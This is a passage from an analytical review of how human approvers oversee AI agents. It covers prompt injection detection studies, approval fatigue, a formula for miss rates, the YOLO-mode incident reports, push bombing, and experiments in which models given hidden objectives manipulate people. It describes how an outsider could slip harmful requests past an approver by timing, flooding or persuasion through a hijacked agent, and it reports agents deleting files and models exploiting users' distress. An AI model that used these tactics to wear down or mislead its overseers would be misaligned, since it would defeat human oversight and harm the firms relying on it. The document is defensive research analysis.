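The paper's group sizes are inconsistent. The text gives 101 people for the static notice, 103 for the reminders and 99 for the alerts, but the tables give 183, 60 and 60. The published percentages match the group sizes in the tables, but only if they are percentages of task attempts rather than of people. For example, 183 people doing three tasks each make 549 attempts, and 47 of those is 8.6%. The abstract is therefore wrong to say that 8.6% of participants noticed an attack. Across all three groups, 85 of the 303 people, or 28%, noticed something at least once.

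Li and colleagues say that random assignment produced balanced groups, but the groups had 183, 60 and 60 people. If something other than chance decided who saw which warning, part of the difference in results between the warnings could come from differences between the people in each group.

Some of the paper's statistics are also inconsistent. People who noticed an attack had started out with less trust in AI, and the p-value for this difference is 0.021 in the text but 0.007 in the table. (A p-value is the probability of a result at least this large if there were no real effect, and researchers often use 0.05 as a cut-off.) The p-value for how often people said they double-check AI output is 0.045 in the text but 0.054 in the table, so only the first is below the cut-off. In another analysis in the paper, initial trust had no predictive value, although that analysis may cover a different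 subset of participants.

The evidence for the expert's paradox is weak. Under the static notice, technical professionals noticed the attack in 14 of 207 attempts and others in 33 of 342, but Li and colleagues do not report a statistical test of this difference. If the two groups were equally good at noticing, a difference at least that large would occur by chance about one time in four. "Expert" also seems to mean anyone with a technical job, even when the task was writing a cover letter or choosing a ride.

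The study had no group that worked with an uncorrupted agent. Some people will answer "unsure" even about good work, and without that comparison the study cannot show how many of the 8.6% did so. The published sample of the questionnaire also later reveals the manipulation and asks how serious it was. If the other questionnaires do the same, anyone who had filled in one knew what to look for in the next. Both problems would make people look more observant than they were.

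Other features of the study could have the opposite effect. The participants had no money or job at stake, and they had to recall afterwards what they had noticed. Some may have seen the odd spelling in the cover letter and thought it too trivial to report.

The low rate of noticing probably holds despite these limitations, at least for people doing an unfamiliar job with little warning. Interrupting them probably helps, since the gap between 47 of 549 attempts and 45 of 180 is too large to be chance, although an alert may have given some people the answer. The difference between reminders and alerts is only nine attempts out of 180 and could easily be luck. People who were sure of their ability to spot problems noticed no more than people who were not, and that finding also looks sound.

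The study did not measure whether anyone would have approved a harmful action. In several of the jobs there was nothing to approve, and the e-mail agent had already sent the data. An approver might also refuse a request without recognising an attack, or have doubts and accept it anyway.

### From noticing to approving

Hossain and colleagues tested whether people approve fewer harmful requests when the approval prompt tells them more. They showed 80 unpaid volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Volunteers who saw a conventional prompt, with a short description of the action, approved 55.0% of the harmful requests. The rate fell to 43.3% among those who saw the exact details of the action, and to 32.5% among those who also saw the user's original restrictions and a full log of the agent's steps. A fourth group saw the same facts as in the log, but with the relevant ones combined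 into a statement of the action's consequence, and approved 24.2% of the harmful requests. The difference between the last two groups could be due to chance.

About two thirds of the harmful requests resembled the auditor's report, in that nothing in the request itself revealed the problem. People with the conventional prompt had little information to judge by, so the 55.0% reflects the prompt as much as their judgment. The result for the group with the full log is more worrying, because they had everything they needed on the screen and still approved about a third of the harmful requests. They also took a median of 38.6 seconds per decision, compared with 16.3 seconds for the conventional prompt.

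The statement of consequences also made people a little more suspicious of legitimate requests. They refused 14.2% of them, compared with 8.3% under the conventional prompt. Far fewer than half of the requests that real approvers see are bad, so real approvers may be less alert than the people in the study.

In *I know it's not right, but that's what it said to do*, Lit, Crowder and colleagues (2025) studied what people do when they doubt a chatbot's security advice. They asked 15 people to set up a work laptop with the chatbot's help. The five tasks concerned passwords, firewalls, antivirus software, encryption and screen locks. The chatbot gave good advice for the first three tasks. The researchers then secretly switched to a version they had trained to give bad advice, such as choosing a password of three or four characters.

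Participants completed 16 of the 30 compromised tasks by following the bad advice, often despite distrusting it. The researchers classified participants as trusting the bad chatbot in 11 tasks and distrusting it in 17. One participant had "little confidence" in the firewall instructions but followed them because they had no idea how else to configure a firewall. Several people said they would not trust a chatbot on security, although they had just followed one.

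Prior knowledge gave some protection. Most participants rejected the advice to turn off the screen lock, since they could see why an unlocked laptop is a risk. The advice to run several antivirus programs at once fooled more of them because an extra line of defence sounds sensible, although the programs can interfere with one another. Participants also tended to believe the chatbot's advice more readily when its directions through the Windows menus worked. An approver could likewise trust an agent too much because it gets the invoice number and the amount right.

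The study is small, and its counts are not quite consistent. Lit and colleagues also say that eight people followed all the bad advice and four followed some of it, which implies at least 20 tasks instead of 16. Their attacker had altered the model itself, which requires far more access than sending an e-mail. The participants had no internet connection, so they couldn't get a second opinion, and they may have felt obliged to finish the tasks. A finance manager who phones the supplier is better placed than they were.

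### Overseeing an agent on manipulative websites

An outsider can influence an agent through a website's design as well as through planted text. A website's owner can use dark patterns, which are designs that steer visitors into choices they would not otherwise make, such as a consent box ticked in advance. Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, built 16 websites with one dark pattern each. Their 22 participants did half of the tasks alone, and for the other half watched recordings of Operator, OpenAI's web-browsing agent. They could pause the recording, approve by letting it continue, or disagree by skipping it.

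People avoided more of the tricks when overseeing the agent than when working alone. Tang and colleagues report this in 14 of the 16 tasks, but their table shows an improvement in ten, no change in four and a worse result in two. The largest gain was for pre-ticked boxes, which 33.3% of people avoided alone and 80.0% avoided while overseeing the agent. Each percentage comes from about a dozen people or fewer.

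Participants also noticed less manipulation when overseeing the agent, reporting none in 66% of those tasks, compared with 59% of the tasks they did alone. Tang and colleagues attribute this to attentional tunnelling, in which people looked only at what the agent was doing. One participant said of the products on a page, "The AI agent clicked one for me; I did not even see other ones." Participants also had to watch the agent's written plan and its actions side by side, and 13 of the 22 had to guess why it made its choices.

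People could avoid tricks they had not noticed partly because they stopped the agent whenever it did something unexpected, such as skipping the terms and conditions, and partly because Operator avoided most of the tricks itself. When Tang and colleagues tested Operator without an overseer, it avoided 11 of the 16 tricks and stopped to ask the user about the other five. When people oversaw it, at least 90% of them avoided each of those 11 tricks. The rates were lower for the five tricks that Operator had referred to its user, at 82%, 80%, 50%, 33% and 25%.

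### What people miss when nobody is attacking

All of these experiments involve manipulation, so they can't show how much an approver would have missed without it. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) helps fill that gap with a study of 36 people who each used a coding agent to complete six short programming tasks. In two of the tasks, the agent's code was correct. In another two, it failed automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two, it had silent defects, meaning it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functions.

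Participants failed to fix 43 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result (61%). In 34 of those cases, they rated their confidence in the finished code at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was nearly as high when they had missed a defect as when they had fixed it. Time spent was a better indicator of whether they had fixed the defect. They averaged 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed it and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they didn't.

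Laziness explains little of this. In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did some checking beyond the compulsory automatic checks. In 23 cases, however, their checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its own code. A thief could exploit this kind of circular evidence. In another five, they investigated a plausible risk unrelated to the defect. They produced evidence that could reveal the defect in 35 cases, but in five of these they didn't understand it.

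One of the tasks resembled the finance manager's work. The program had to keep a running total of a customer's charges, and the agent's version ignored refunds instead of subtracting them. Running the example again or testing with a cancelled charge would not expose the error. To catch it, a participant had to think of entering a charge and an equal refund, and then notice that the total was not zero.

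Skill seemed to help, contrary to the expert's paradox. Advanced programmers fixed 57.1% of the silent defects, intermediate ones 39.1% and beginners 16.7%, although there were only seven advanced programmers and six beginners. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Perhaps people are protected by knowing the specific work they are reviewing, which would fit the results of the chatbot experiment. Someone who knows a supplier may therefore be better at approving a change to its bank details than someone who knows about computers.

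The study also bears on whether an attack makes people more careful afterwards. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when they had completed one correct task in between. The second group had only six people, so the drop is suggestive at most, but it gives reason to doubt that the good intentions in the HAT-Lab study would last. Longer-term feedback may do more. Participants saw their results after the first three tasks, and the share of silent defects they fixed then rose from 27.8% to 51.4%, though practice could account for some of the improvement.

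The 61% is a rough baseline for an attacker, who doesn't need to make approvers careless if they already accept most errors that nothing on the screen reveals. It comes from short, low-stakes exercises, and a manager might take more care over a large payment. None of these experiments compared an attack with an ordinary error in the same task, so they don't show how much an attacker could raise the miss rate. The type of error does matter. Participants fixed the silent defect 75% of the time in the refunds task, but only 8% of the time in the hardest one. The researchers assigned these tasks at random, whereas an attacker who knows which errors people overlook can choose one.

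## Exhausting the approver's attention

The volunteers in these experiments made only a few decisions each. An approver at work may answer that many prompts by mid-morning every day, and nearly all of them will be harmless. Even a mediocre request from an outsider may succeed if it arrives when the approver isn't reading carefully.

People use the term "approval fatigue" for at least four conditions that lead to this loss of care: tiredness, habituation, workload pressure and a reasonable rise in trust. All four make an approver say yes more quickly, but they differ in what restores careful reading and in how much of the cause an outsider controls.

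### Four conditions behind a careless yes

An approver who has worked too long gets tired. Their judgment should then get worse for every kind of request, including unusual ones, and recover after a night's sleep. Salerno, Gao and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners for *Let the Agent Do It?* (October 2026) about how they answer permission requests from AI agents. One who reads each request before deciding said this "really is exhausting". An outsider can tire a finance manager further by creating work, but that is slow. Timing matters more, since a request sent late on a Friday reaches a manager who is already tired.

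Habituation is the weakening of a response to something that keeps recurring without consequence. It can happen even when a person is well rested and has little to review. If approvers habituate, their attention should drop when prompts look alike and return when one looks different. Another interviewee worried about permissions at first, then noticed that the requests were all similar and "stopped caring". The prompts look alike mostly because the product's layout is fixed, but an outsider can strengthen the effect by causing more harmless requests of a familiar kind.

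Under workload pressure, an alert approver may still skim because there are more requests than time allows or because something else is due. Careful reading should return as soon as the queue clears. An interviewee with three hours to deliver software said they would test and ship what the agent had written without reading it. This is the condition outsiders control most, since they can affect how many requests arrive and when. The earlier example, in which 36 requests compete for ten phone calls, involves only workload pressure.

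The last condition can be reasonable. If an agent has made 200 sound requests, the manager has some evidence that the next one is sound too, and can spend less time on it. A manager who trusts an agent for this reason should still react when it does something odd, and become more careful after catching a mistake. Anthropic's data on Claude Code use fit this pattern. According to Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code*, experienced users let the agent work for longer without approving each step, but also interrupt it more often when something seems unusual.

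An outsider doesn't have to earn this trust, because the agent's ordinary good work has already built it. But the agent's record is little evidence of whether the people who write to it are honest. Two hundred correct updates show that the accounts agent reads letters accurately, not that the next letter is honest, particularly if it comes from someone who has never written before. A manager can reasonably worry less about the agent's mistakes because of that record, but it doesn't justify worrying less about a thief's lies.

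Salerno and colleagues followed the interviews with a survey of 115 practitioners, 107 of whom answered the questions about permissions. About a third (33.6%) said they had become less careful over time. Just under half said they read requests carefully, a third said they skim them, and a fifth said they approve by default. The researchers recruited respondents through contacts and social media and relied on self-reports. Few people like to admit to carelessness, so the true figures could well be worse. Becoming less careful over time is consistent with both habituation and earned trust, and the survey cannot separate them.

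More than three quarters of the practitioners said they look harder at requests to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they do so when a request is unexpected. This helps the approver unless the attacker can make a harmful request look expected, as the forged notice about bank details does.

### How the miss rate depends on reading

A simple formula shows how much a loss of reading could matter. Suppose the approver reads a fraction *r* of requests and accepts the rest unread. When they do read a bad request, they spot it with probability *d*. They therefore catch a bad request with probability *r* × *d*, and the miss rate is:

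miss rate = 1 − *rd*

The inputs in this table are illustrative and do not come from any experiment.

| Fraction read (*r*) | Chance of spotting a bad request when reading (*d*) | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.6 | 40% |
| 0.5 | 0.6 | 70% |
| 0.2 | 0.6 | 88% |
| 0.2 | 0.3 | 94% |

An approver who reads half of the requests misses 70% of the bad ones. If the volume grows and the approver reads only a fifth, the miss rate rises to 88%. The approver then catches 12% of bad requests instead of 30%, so the attacker's risk of being stopped falls by more than half. The last row accounts for the fact that someone in a hurry probably also reads less well.

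Overloading an approver with requests does the most damage when the approver is careful. Someone who reads every request and spots nine in ten bad ones misses 10% of them. If volume makes that person read only three requests in ten, they miss 73%. An approver who was already missing 85% can't get much worse, so an attacker would gain little by wearing them down.

Reading more requests only partly solves the problem. With *d* at 0.6, an approver who reads every request still misses 40% of the bad ones. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers approved about a third of the harmful requests even with a full log on the screen. Paying more attention doesn't help an approver who doesn't know what to look for or whose screen doesn't show it.

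The formula treats all requests alike, which the survey suggests is wrong. A manager might read a fifth of all requests but three fifths of those that change bank details. With *d* at 0.6, the miss rate for a forged change would then be 64% instead of 88%. A firm using the formula should estimate *r* separately for requests that could do real damage.

Flooding an approver with forged requests can backfire, because each forgery is another chance for the attacker to be caught. Suppose a thief adds thirty forged requests to a manager's queue, and the manager reads a fifth of the requests and spots 60% of the forgeries among those. Each forgery has only a 12% chance of being caught, but if the catches are independent, the chance that all thirty get through is about 2%, and a single catch can alert the manager to the rest. Extra volume therefore helps the attacker mainly when the extra requests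 are harmless, or when the manager treats each forgery as an isolated mistake.

### What a 93% acceptance rate can show

Users accept 93% of Claude Code's permission prompts, according to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic gives this rate as a reason for offering an automated approver instead, and says that people who click "approve" over and over stop paying close attention.

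Approvers may well be accepting prompts carelessly, but a high acceptance rate doesn't prove it. If 70 of 1,000 prompts are bad, an approver who reads everything and never makes a mistake refuses those 70 and accepts 930, or 93%. If only ten are bad, a careless approver could also accept 930 by letting through nine of the bad prompts and refusing the tenth, along with 69 legitimate requests because they would have done the job differently. The acceptance rate is the same, but the first approver misses none of the bad prompts and the second misses 90% of them.

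Telling these approvers apart requires knowing the share of bad requests, though even a rough estimate would help. If 10% of requests were bad and users accepted 93% of all requests, they must have accepted at least 30% of the bad ones. If only 1% were bad, users with the same acceptance rate could have accepted any share of the bad ones, from none to all.

A newer figure has the same problem. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) puts acceptance at 97%, but it also reports that users reject 39% of the plans Claude proposes before starting a job. So users don't accept everything out of reflex. We would expect this contrast from habituation, because plans are less repetitive than permission prompts. But people also have more reason to disagree with a plan, since they may dislike one that is safe, whereas most commands are routine and have nothing wrong with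 them.

*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) reports an experiment that fixed the share of bad requests in advance. Participants without a software background supervised an agent through a simulated day of e-mail, travel and shopping. Seven of the agent's 18 actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass. The 34 participants who had to approve or refuse each action accepted about 73% of the requests overall, far below Claude Code's 93%, but they still accepted 40.3% of the requests that overreached. They also refused about 6% of the actions that the task required.

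Some of the requests counted as bad were mild. Nearly nine in ten participants let the agent phone the airport to confirm the flight, which nobody had asked for but few people would mind. Without that action, the miss rate falls to about 32%. The study also had no outsider trying to deceive anyone, and every prompt described its action truthfully.

Yan's results also give reason to doubt that fewer prompts lead to more careful answers. Another 35 participants set standing rules before the day began, so they saw an average of 10.9 prompts instead of 18. They approved 66.8% of the overreaching requests that reached them. The two groups are not strictly comparable, because people's own rules determined which prompts they saw, and Yan assigned the later recruits only to the group with rules. Still, if repetition were the main reason for careless approval in a session this short, the group with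 fewer prompts should have done better.

Anthropic has tested attention more directly. It hired 1,053 people through a research company for what they knew only as a coding study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. This is a planted request, a harmless imitation of a bad request inserted to see whether the approver refuses it. Only 143 people (13.6%) refused, a miss rate of 86.4%.

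The test measures only the product *rd*. The testers may have read every prompt and recognised the danger 13.6% of the time, read 13.6% of the prompts and recognised it every time, or done something in between. A low *r* seems the likelier explanation because the command was supposed to be obvious, but the remedy depends on which it was. Fewer or more noticeable prompts would help people who aren't reading them, but people who read without understanding need clearer ones.

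Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Tiredness, habituation and growing trust would all produce such a decline. Differences between testers might too, since those who click quickly reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, and Anthropic doesn't say whether it chose the moment for the planted request at random.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because the same announcement made its automated approver the default. The testers were not working on their own projects and had nothing to lose, so they probably refused less often than someone guarding their own files or a firm's bank account would. On the other hand, bad requests in real use are much rarer than one per session, and people tend to overlook what they rarely see. The 86.4% is the best available measurement of how often approvers miss an obvious danger among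 routine prompts, but it is not a reliable estimate for a finance department.

### Seven months of code review

A session in a test environment lasts an hour or two at most, while approvers may work with the same agent for months. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) looked for changes over this longer period by following 400 people who repeatedly reviewed pull requests from coding agents such as GitHub Copilot and Devin. These reviewers produced 11,429 reviews over about seven months of 2025.

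Yu and colleagues split each person's reviews into an earlier and a later period. The approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Of the reviewers, 52% approved a larger share in the later period, 28% approved a smaller share, and the rest didn't change. When the researchers pooled all the reviews and sorted them by their place in each reviewer's sequence, the approval rate rose from 27.9% in the first tenth to 42.4% in the last. This steeper rise is harder to interpret because the last tenth may come largely from the most prolific reviewers.

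Reviewers also wrote less. The number of comments on specific lines of code fell by 22%, from 1.01 to 0.79 per review, and the number of words in them fell by 28%. Meanwhile, the median time between a pull request's opening and its review rose from 3.9 hours to 13.5.

Yu and colleagues consider three explanations. Reviewers may have learned from experience that the agents' code is usually good, and so reasonably trusted it more. They may have had a growing backlog, so that requests waited longer but were eventually approved. Or they may have become habituated, approving by reflex after many good experiences. Yu and colleagues think habituation fits best, combined with a growing workload.

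Their main evidence is that reviewers whose approval rate rose the most also tended to cut back most on commenting (correlation −0.556). Those whose rate rose by more than ten percentage points wrote about half a comment less per review, while those whose rate stayed level wrote about as many as before. Yu and colleagues argue that reviewers who had merely gained justified trust would have approved more often but inspected the code just as thoroughly.

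This argument is weak in two places. Justified trust is a good reason to inspect less. Comments are also a poor measure of inspection, because reviewers mostly comment on what they want changed. If the agents' code got better, a diligent reviewer would write fewer comments and approve more. The study's four main agents all received updates during 2025, and Yu and colleagues had no measure of code quality.

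There is evidence against some simpler explanations. The pull requests didn't get smaller, so by that measure reviewers weren't just receiving easier work. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell from 37.8% in January to 29.1% in June, so reviewers weren't becoming lenient about everything. But one would also expect a gap to open between agents and humans if the agents improved. A further analysis found that a reviewer's experience predicted approval better than the calendar date did, which is evidence against that explanation. However, date and experience rise together for any one person, and the median reviewer had only 17 reviews from which to separate the two.

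The study establishes that reviewers became more approving of agents' work, but not why. After months of exposure, they still withheld approval from more than 60% of what they reviewed. They had code to read and could leave comments without deciding, unlike someone who gets a two-line prompt and must say yes or no before the agent can continue.

### Approvers who stop the prompts altogether

An approver who is tired of prompts can turn them off instead of skimming them. Most coding agents have a setting, which users often call YOLO mode, that lets every action go ahead without approval. While the setting is on, *r* in the formula is zero and the miss rate is 100%.

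*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) collects 290 public reports of coding agents misusing their access to files, dating from February 2024 to March 2026. The agents had wiped drives, overwritten source code and leaked passwords. The researchers judged that the user's review of the agent's actions contributed to the problem in 105 of the reports. In 80 of these, the actions went ahead with automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt gave the user too little information to judge the action, for example by naming a script without showing what it would do. A few reports belong to both groups.

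Most of these 105 cases, then, did not involve somebody reading a prompt carelessly. Zhong and colleagues attribute the automatic approvals to fatigue, since users would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. That is plausible for many users, although some surely turn the prompts off on their first day out of impatience.

The 290 reports also can't be used to calculate a miss rate, because nobody files a report when an approver refuses a bad request and nothing happens. Of the reports, 158 describe confirmed harm, 49 describe a demonstrated way to attack, and 83 describe weaknesses that hadn't been shown to hurt anyone. Prompt injection played a part in 21 of the 290, but Zhong and colleagues don't report how many of those 21 also involved a failure of user review, which would have been the most useful number for judging the threat from outsiders.

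Users often turn prompts off even when nothing has gone wrong. Anthropic reports that 62% of Claude Code users have at some point bypassed permissions or told the agent not to ask again about shell commands, which can do almost anything on a computer. A quarter of interactive sessions began with permission prompts bypassed. Many users had also written rules that looked narrow, such as allowing the agent to run a particular programming language, but in practice allowed nearly everything.

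An outsider gains far more when an approver turns off the prompts than when the approver carelessly approves one request, because turning them off covers every later request as well. Software can also do this for the approver, as some proposed permission systems learn from a user's past choices and answer similar requests automatically. Salerno and colleagues caution against treating repeated approval as a preference, since it may only reflect fatigue or a deadline. A system that made this mistake could turn one afternoon of tired or rushed approvals into a lasting permission, and an outsider who had caused the fatigue or time pressure would benefit long afterwards.

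### Login requests as a precedent

Criminals already break into accounts by wearing people down with approval requests. Many employers protect logins with multifactor authentication, which requires something in addition to a password. A common version sends a notification to the employee's phone, and the employee presses a button to approve the login.

An attacker who has stolen the password can trigger these notifications at will. CISA's *Implementing Number Matching in MFA Applications* (2022), a fact sheet from the US government's cybersecurity agency, describes attackers who generate hundreds of them in a short time. Some people press "approve" by accident, some do it to stop the notifications, and some mistake one of the requests for their own. Security specialists call the technique MFA fatigue or push bombing.

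Push bombing has worked against large companies. The FBI's *Scattered Spider* (2023), an advisory published with agencies from four countries and updated in July 2025, describes how a criminal group that steals data for extortion sent employees repeated login notifications that led them to press "Accept". A joint advisory published by the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security reports that Iranian attackers have also used push bombing to get into organisations since October 2023. Neither advisory gives a success rate.

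Push bombing uses repetition differently from the miss-rate example, where harmless requests distract the approver from a single bad one. In push bombing, every request is bad, and the attacker needs only one to be accepted. If an employee had a 1% chance of accepting each notification, 200 notifications would give the attacker an 87% chance of getting in, assuming the chances were independent. The employee needn't be habituated or tired beforehand, since ten minutes of repeated notifications at night may be enough to get one accepted.

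The comparison with AI agents is partly reassuring. A push-bombing attacker needs the password first, and the employee can follow the easy rule of refusing any login they didn't start. A flood of identical requests from the accounts agent would also look strange, and the finance manager could block the sender or pause the agent.

In other respects the finance manager is worse off. The firm bought the agents to start requests on their own, so the manager can't refuse every request that arrives unprompted. An outsider may need only an address that the agent reads, not a password. The stopgap that CISA recommends for logins doesn't help here either. It makes the employee copy a number from the login screen into the phone, which defeats push bombing because the attacker is the one who sees that screen. A finance manager can see any number the software displays with an agent's prompt, so copying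 it would slow them down without revealing who wrote to the agent.

There appears to be no public record of a real attack of this kind through an AI agent, though security researchers are familiar with the idea. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to a widely used standard for connecting agents to tools, has an entry for approval fatigue, but its scenarios are hypothetical. *Hardware Keystores for AI Agent Signing Workflows* (2026) cites earlier work by Franklin and colleagues that also classes approval fatigue as an attack. In *Approve What, Exactly?* (2026), Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill found that none of the seven agent frameworks where they could measure this limited floods of approval requests, but their estimates of how often a flood succeeds come from simulated approvers, not people.

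A lack of known cases is only moderate evidence that attackers aren't trying to exhaust approvers. The logs of a successful attempt would show a busy day and a normal approval, and the victim might blame the agent or themselves. But attackers may also have had little reason to try. If users have turned approval prompts off, or already miss most dangerous commands, an outsider who gets past the model doesn't need to tire anyone out.

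## Persuading the approver through a trusted assistant

Social engineering means getting someone to act against their interest or duty by exploiting their trust, respect for authority, sense of urgency or sympathy. It usually involves some lying, but it differs from misleading an approver about an action, because the approver may know exactly what the action is and still be talked into it.

Suppose the finance manager knows that the agent has proposed changing a supplier's bank details, that nobody has phoned the supplier, and that the firm's rules require a call. The agent adds that the supplier can't pay its staff until Friday's invoice clears, and the manager waives the call out of sympathy. The manager is wrong about the supplier's wages but understands that the payment will go to an unverified account. This manager would learn nothing new from the statement of consequences that worked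 best in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

An agent can also have good reasons to press for an approval. If a late fee really is due on Friday, the manager should hear about it. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026) calls this rational persuasion, because it gives people facts and leaves them free to weigh them. It defines manipulation as influence that bypasses or weakens a person's ability to reason, for example by exploiting a bias or misrepresenting the facts. A misinformed agent is hard to classify this way, because it may pass on the thief's story about unpaid wages in a sincere attempt to help, while the manager feels the same pressure as if the agent were lying.

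### What an assistant adds to an outsider's reach

A thief who e-mails the manager directly is a stranger and has only one message in which to persuade them. Working through the agent can give the thief four further advantages. A brief injection, which affects the agent for a single task, provides only some of them. The rest require lasting control, in which the thief's instructions keep influencing the agent over many exchanges, perhaps through a false entry in its memory.

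| Advantage | Brief injection | Lasting control |
|---|---|---|
| The manager already trusts the agent | Yes | Yes, until the agent's behaviour arouses suspicion |
| The agent knows things about the manager | Only what it already has to hand | Yes, and it can learn more |
| The agent is present when the manager decides | Yes, through the approval prompt | Yes, and also beforehand |
| The agent can answer the manager's doubts | Only if the injection still affects it when the manager asks | Yes |

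A misinformed agent complicates the last row because it can answer doubts by repeating the forged notice, even when no one controls it.

Knowledge of the approver matters because models will use it. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, tested 15 models as customer service assistants in 540 everyday scenarios. They first recorded which of two options each model recommended on its own, then secretly instructed it to promote the other one. Fourteen did so, and 12 also exploited a customer's distress or money worries. Among the nine open-source models, customers who mentioned being short of money were 10.4 percentage points more likely to face this kind of pressure than those who said money was no problem, after adjusting for how the models behaved without the instruction. A manager who tells the agent about a terrible week could be giving it similar material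 to exploit.

The instruction in this study came from the business that ran the assistant, and developers train models to give such instructions more weight than text in a stranger's e-mail. An injected instruction should therefore succeed less often. Results also varied widely between models. Google's Gemini models promoted the assigned option in 86.5% to 91.4% of replies when the instruction's aim was explicit, while OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol never exceeded 2.1% under any version of the instruction. Choosing a resistant model can therefore help defend against a hijacked agent, though it wouldn't stop an uncompromised agent from repeating a thief's story. Jiang and colleagues measured only what the assistants wrote, so other experiments are needed to test whether people give in.

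### Advisers with a hidden objective

*Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (Sabour, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiment that most closely matches a hijacked agent. In it, 233 people faced hypothetical decisions about either purchases or personal conflicts. Each decision had one good option and three harmful ones, such as a product with far more features than the person needed. Participants rated the options before and after talking to an AI adviser. One group had a neutral adviser, a second had an adviser with a hidden objective to promote a harmful option, and a third had an adviser with the same kind of objective plus a set of established psychological tactics.

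The hidden objective had a large effect. In the purchasing decisions, the odds that a participant ended up rating the promoted option above the best one were 5.2 times as high with the plain hidden objective as with the neutral adviser, and 8.0 times as high when the adviser also had the tactics. For the personal conflicts, the figures were 5.5 and 5.7. (Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 20% of people would make a bad choice anyway, multiplying the odds by five raises that to about 56%.)

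The tactics added little in most comparisons. In the personal conflicts, participants switched to a harmful option in 42.3% of cases when the adviser had only the hidden objective, 41.5% when it also had the tactics, and 12.8% when it was neutral. An outsider may therefore need no skill in psychology, since a capable model can produce the arguments once it is given an outcome to aim for.

Most participants also liked the advisers that worked against them. In the purchasing decisions, 86.8% found the plain hidden-objective adviser helpful, and 78.9% said the same of the one with tactics. Without being asked, 13.2% of participants with the plain adviser and 28.9% with the one using tactics mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, while nobody with the neutral adviser did. Heavy-handed tactics may have revealed the adviser's motive to some people, which would give a careful attacker a reason to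 avoid them.

These participants sought advice on hypothetical decisions, often with no strong view of their own, and had no rule about which option to refuse. The finance manager has such a rule, could lose their job for breaking it, and may have dealt with the supplier for years, all of which should make them harder to persuade. But the participants also had no working relationship with the adviser and no deadline, so the experiment left out some of the pressures that an attacker could exploit at a real firm.

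People can reasonably disagree about how to handle a quarrel, so the lack of a right answer could also explain part of the effect. In *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026) tested a choice that had a right answer, between two fictional index funds, one of which was better in every respect. A chatbot that promoted the worse fund cut the share of people choosing the better one by almost 30 percentage points. Human advisers who were paid to persuade also changed people's choices, but significantly less. So people will follow an assistant to a plainly worse option, at least when it takes some financial knowledge to see that it is worse.

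### Manipulative language and actual influence

A firm might hope to catch a hijacked agent by scanning its messages for manipulative language. Akbulut and colleagues tested the assumption behind this approach in nine studies using Google's Gemini 3 Pro, with 10,101 participants in the UK, the US and India. The studies covered public policy, personal finance and health.

Participants gave an opinion, such as how to divide a sum between a safe fund and a risky one. Two thirds of them then discussed it with the model for at least five exchanges. In one version, the researchers gave the model a covert goal and told it to use specific manipulative techniques to pursue it. In the other, they gave it the covert goal without telling it to manipulate, and told it not to deceive anyone. The remaining third read cards that argued for one side. Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and could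 back it with part of their bonus pay.

Akbulut and colleagues measure how often a model tries to manipulate people (propensity) separately from how often people change their minds or behaviour (efficacy). In the policy studies, 30.3% of the model's responses contained a manipulative technique when the researchers asked for them, compared with 8.8% when they didn't. Among people who initially opposed the model's position, about 49% switched sides in the first case and 46% in the second, a difference that could easily be chance. Of those who read the cards, 31% switched.

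Appeals to fear or guilt seemed to backfire, as people changed their opinions less in conversations that used them. People changed their opinions more in conversations that cast doubt on other sources of information. These are only correlations, and the model may have appealed to fear when someone was already resisting. The measure of propensity is also imperfect because it relies on a second AI system to identify the techniques, and that system agreed with human raters only 57% of the time on a set of deliberately difficult cases.

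The finance results are the most relevant to an approver. Of the people whose first choice went against the model's goal, 65% switched funds after talking to the model instructed to manipulate, 62% after talking to the model without that instruction, and 35% after reading the cards. The effect on behaviour was smaller, with 62%, 60% and 52% respectively staking some of a £1 bonus (or a similar amount) on their chosen strategy. Approving a payment is also behaviour, so the changes in opinion probably overstate how many approvers would act.

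In health, the model without instructions to manipulate did no better than the cards, and on one measure it did worse. Results in India also differed from those in the UK and the US on most measures. A firm therefore can't apply a persuasion rate from one kind of decision to its own finance team. It can more safely assume that an agent could talk a manager out of a phone call in calm, polite, factual-sounding prose, and that a filter looking for threats and guilt trips would miss it.

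People also find it hard to detect the motive behind such prose. Jiang and colleagues told the assistants to hide their objective, and two human annotators tried to tell whether a recommendation came from a secret instruction or from the model's own judgement. The annotators were right 56% and 66% of the time, compared with about 50% for guessing.

### Trusting an assistant that is always wrong

Approvers might learn from experience to distrust a bad agent. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong et al., 2026) tested this in four experiments, mostly with psychology students. Participants answered 30 reasoning questions, each with two possible answers, and then discussed five of them with an assistant that the researchers had told to argue for a particular answer. In the first four conversations, the assistant was always right for some participants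 and always wrong for others. In the fifth, it disagreed with every participant.

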